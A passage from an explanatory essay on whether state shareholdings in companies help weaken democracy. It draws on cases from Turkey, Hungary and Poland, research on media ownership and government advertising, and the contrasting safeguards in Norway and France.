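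Turkey's earlier history fits this pattern less well. The deposit fund sold Sabah and ATV in 2007, before the 2010 referendum that changed how the country appoints senior judges and well before V-Dem stopped classifying Turkey as a democracy. The fund was using powers that parliament had granted after a banking crisis, for reasons few people objected to. This is the best evidence in the three countries that state control of companies can come early in the weakening of democracy and make the later steps easier.

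Shareholdings can also speed up a democratic decline they did not start. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) found that, in four Argentine newspapers, a typical rise in monthly government advertising was associated with about a quarter of a front page less coverage of government scandals that month. A government that gets kinder coverage may win more seats, and with them the power to change more laws. V-Dem's reports find that media censorship is the tactic governments use most often when they weaken a democracy, so these governments probably want any corporate power that helps them censor. But the effect has limits, since Orbán lost in 2026 despite the support of KESMA, the foundations and the state's advertising budget.

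Djankov and colleagues (2003) examined 97 countries in *Who Owns the Media?* and found that greater state ownership of the media went with less press freedom and fewer political rights. Cross-country studies cannot settle whether autocrats buy newspapers or state newspapers help to produce autocrats. The study also does not cover oil companies or telecoms networks, where state holdings are much more common among healthy democracies.

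### Large state holdings in Norway and France

Norway's government owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and about 54% of the telecoms company Telenor, far more than Hungary held in MOL or Poland held in Orlen when that company bought the newspapers. Yet V-Dem ranks Norway among the world's most democratic countries. A large state shareholding is therefore not enough to cause democratic backsliding.

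Norway limits what ministers can do with the state's shares. The government explains its reasons for owning each company in a report to parliament, and acts through the shareholders' meeting instead of instructing managers. By long-standing practice, ministers and the officials who handle the shares don't sit on the boards. A 2008 law forbids media owners to overrule their editors on editorial matters, and this would apply to a state-controlled company that bought newspapers, as Orlen did in Poland. These rules work partly because Norway had independent courts and a free press before it had any oil. A government with a compliant parliament could repeal them, and nobody knows how well they would withstand a party that wanted to.

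France came closer to the Polish case. In 2010 the newspaper Le Monde was short of money and looking for a buyer, and the telecoms company Orange joined one of the two bids. The French state held about 27% of Orange, almost the same as the Polish state's later share of Orlen. President Nicolas Sarkozy called in the paper's director and reportedly made clear that he opposed the other bidders, three businessmen with left-wing sympathies. But Le Monde's journalists had a say in any sale through an association that owned part of the company. They voted by about nine to one for the bidders Sarkozy opposed, and Orange and its partners withdrew.
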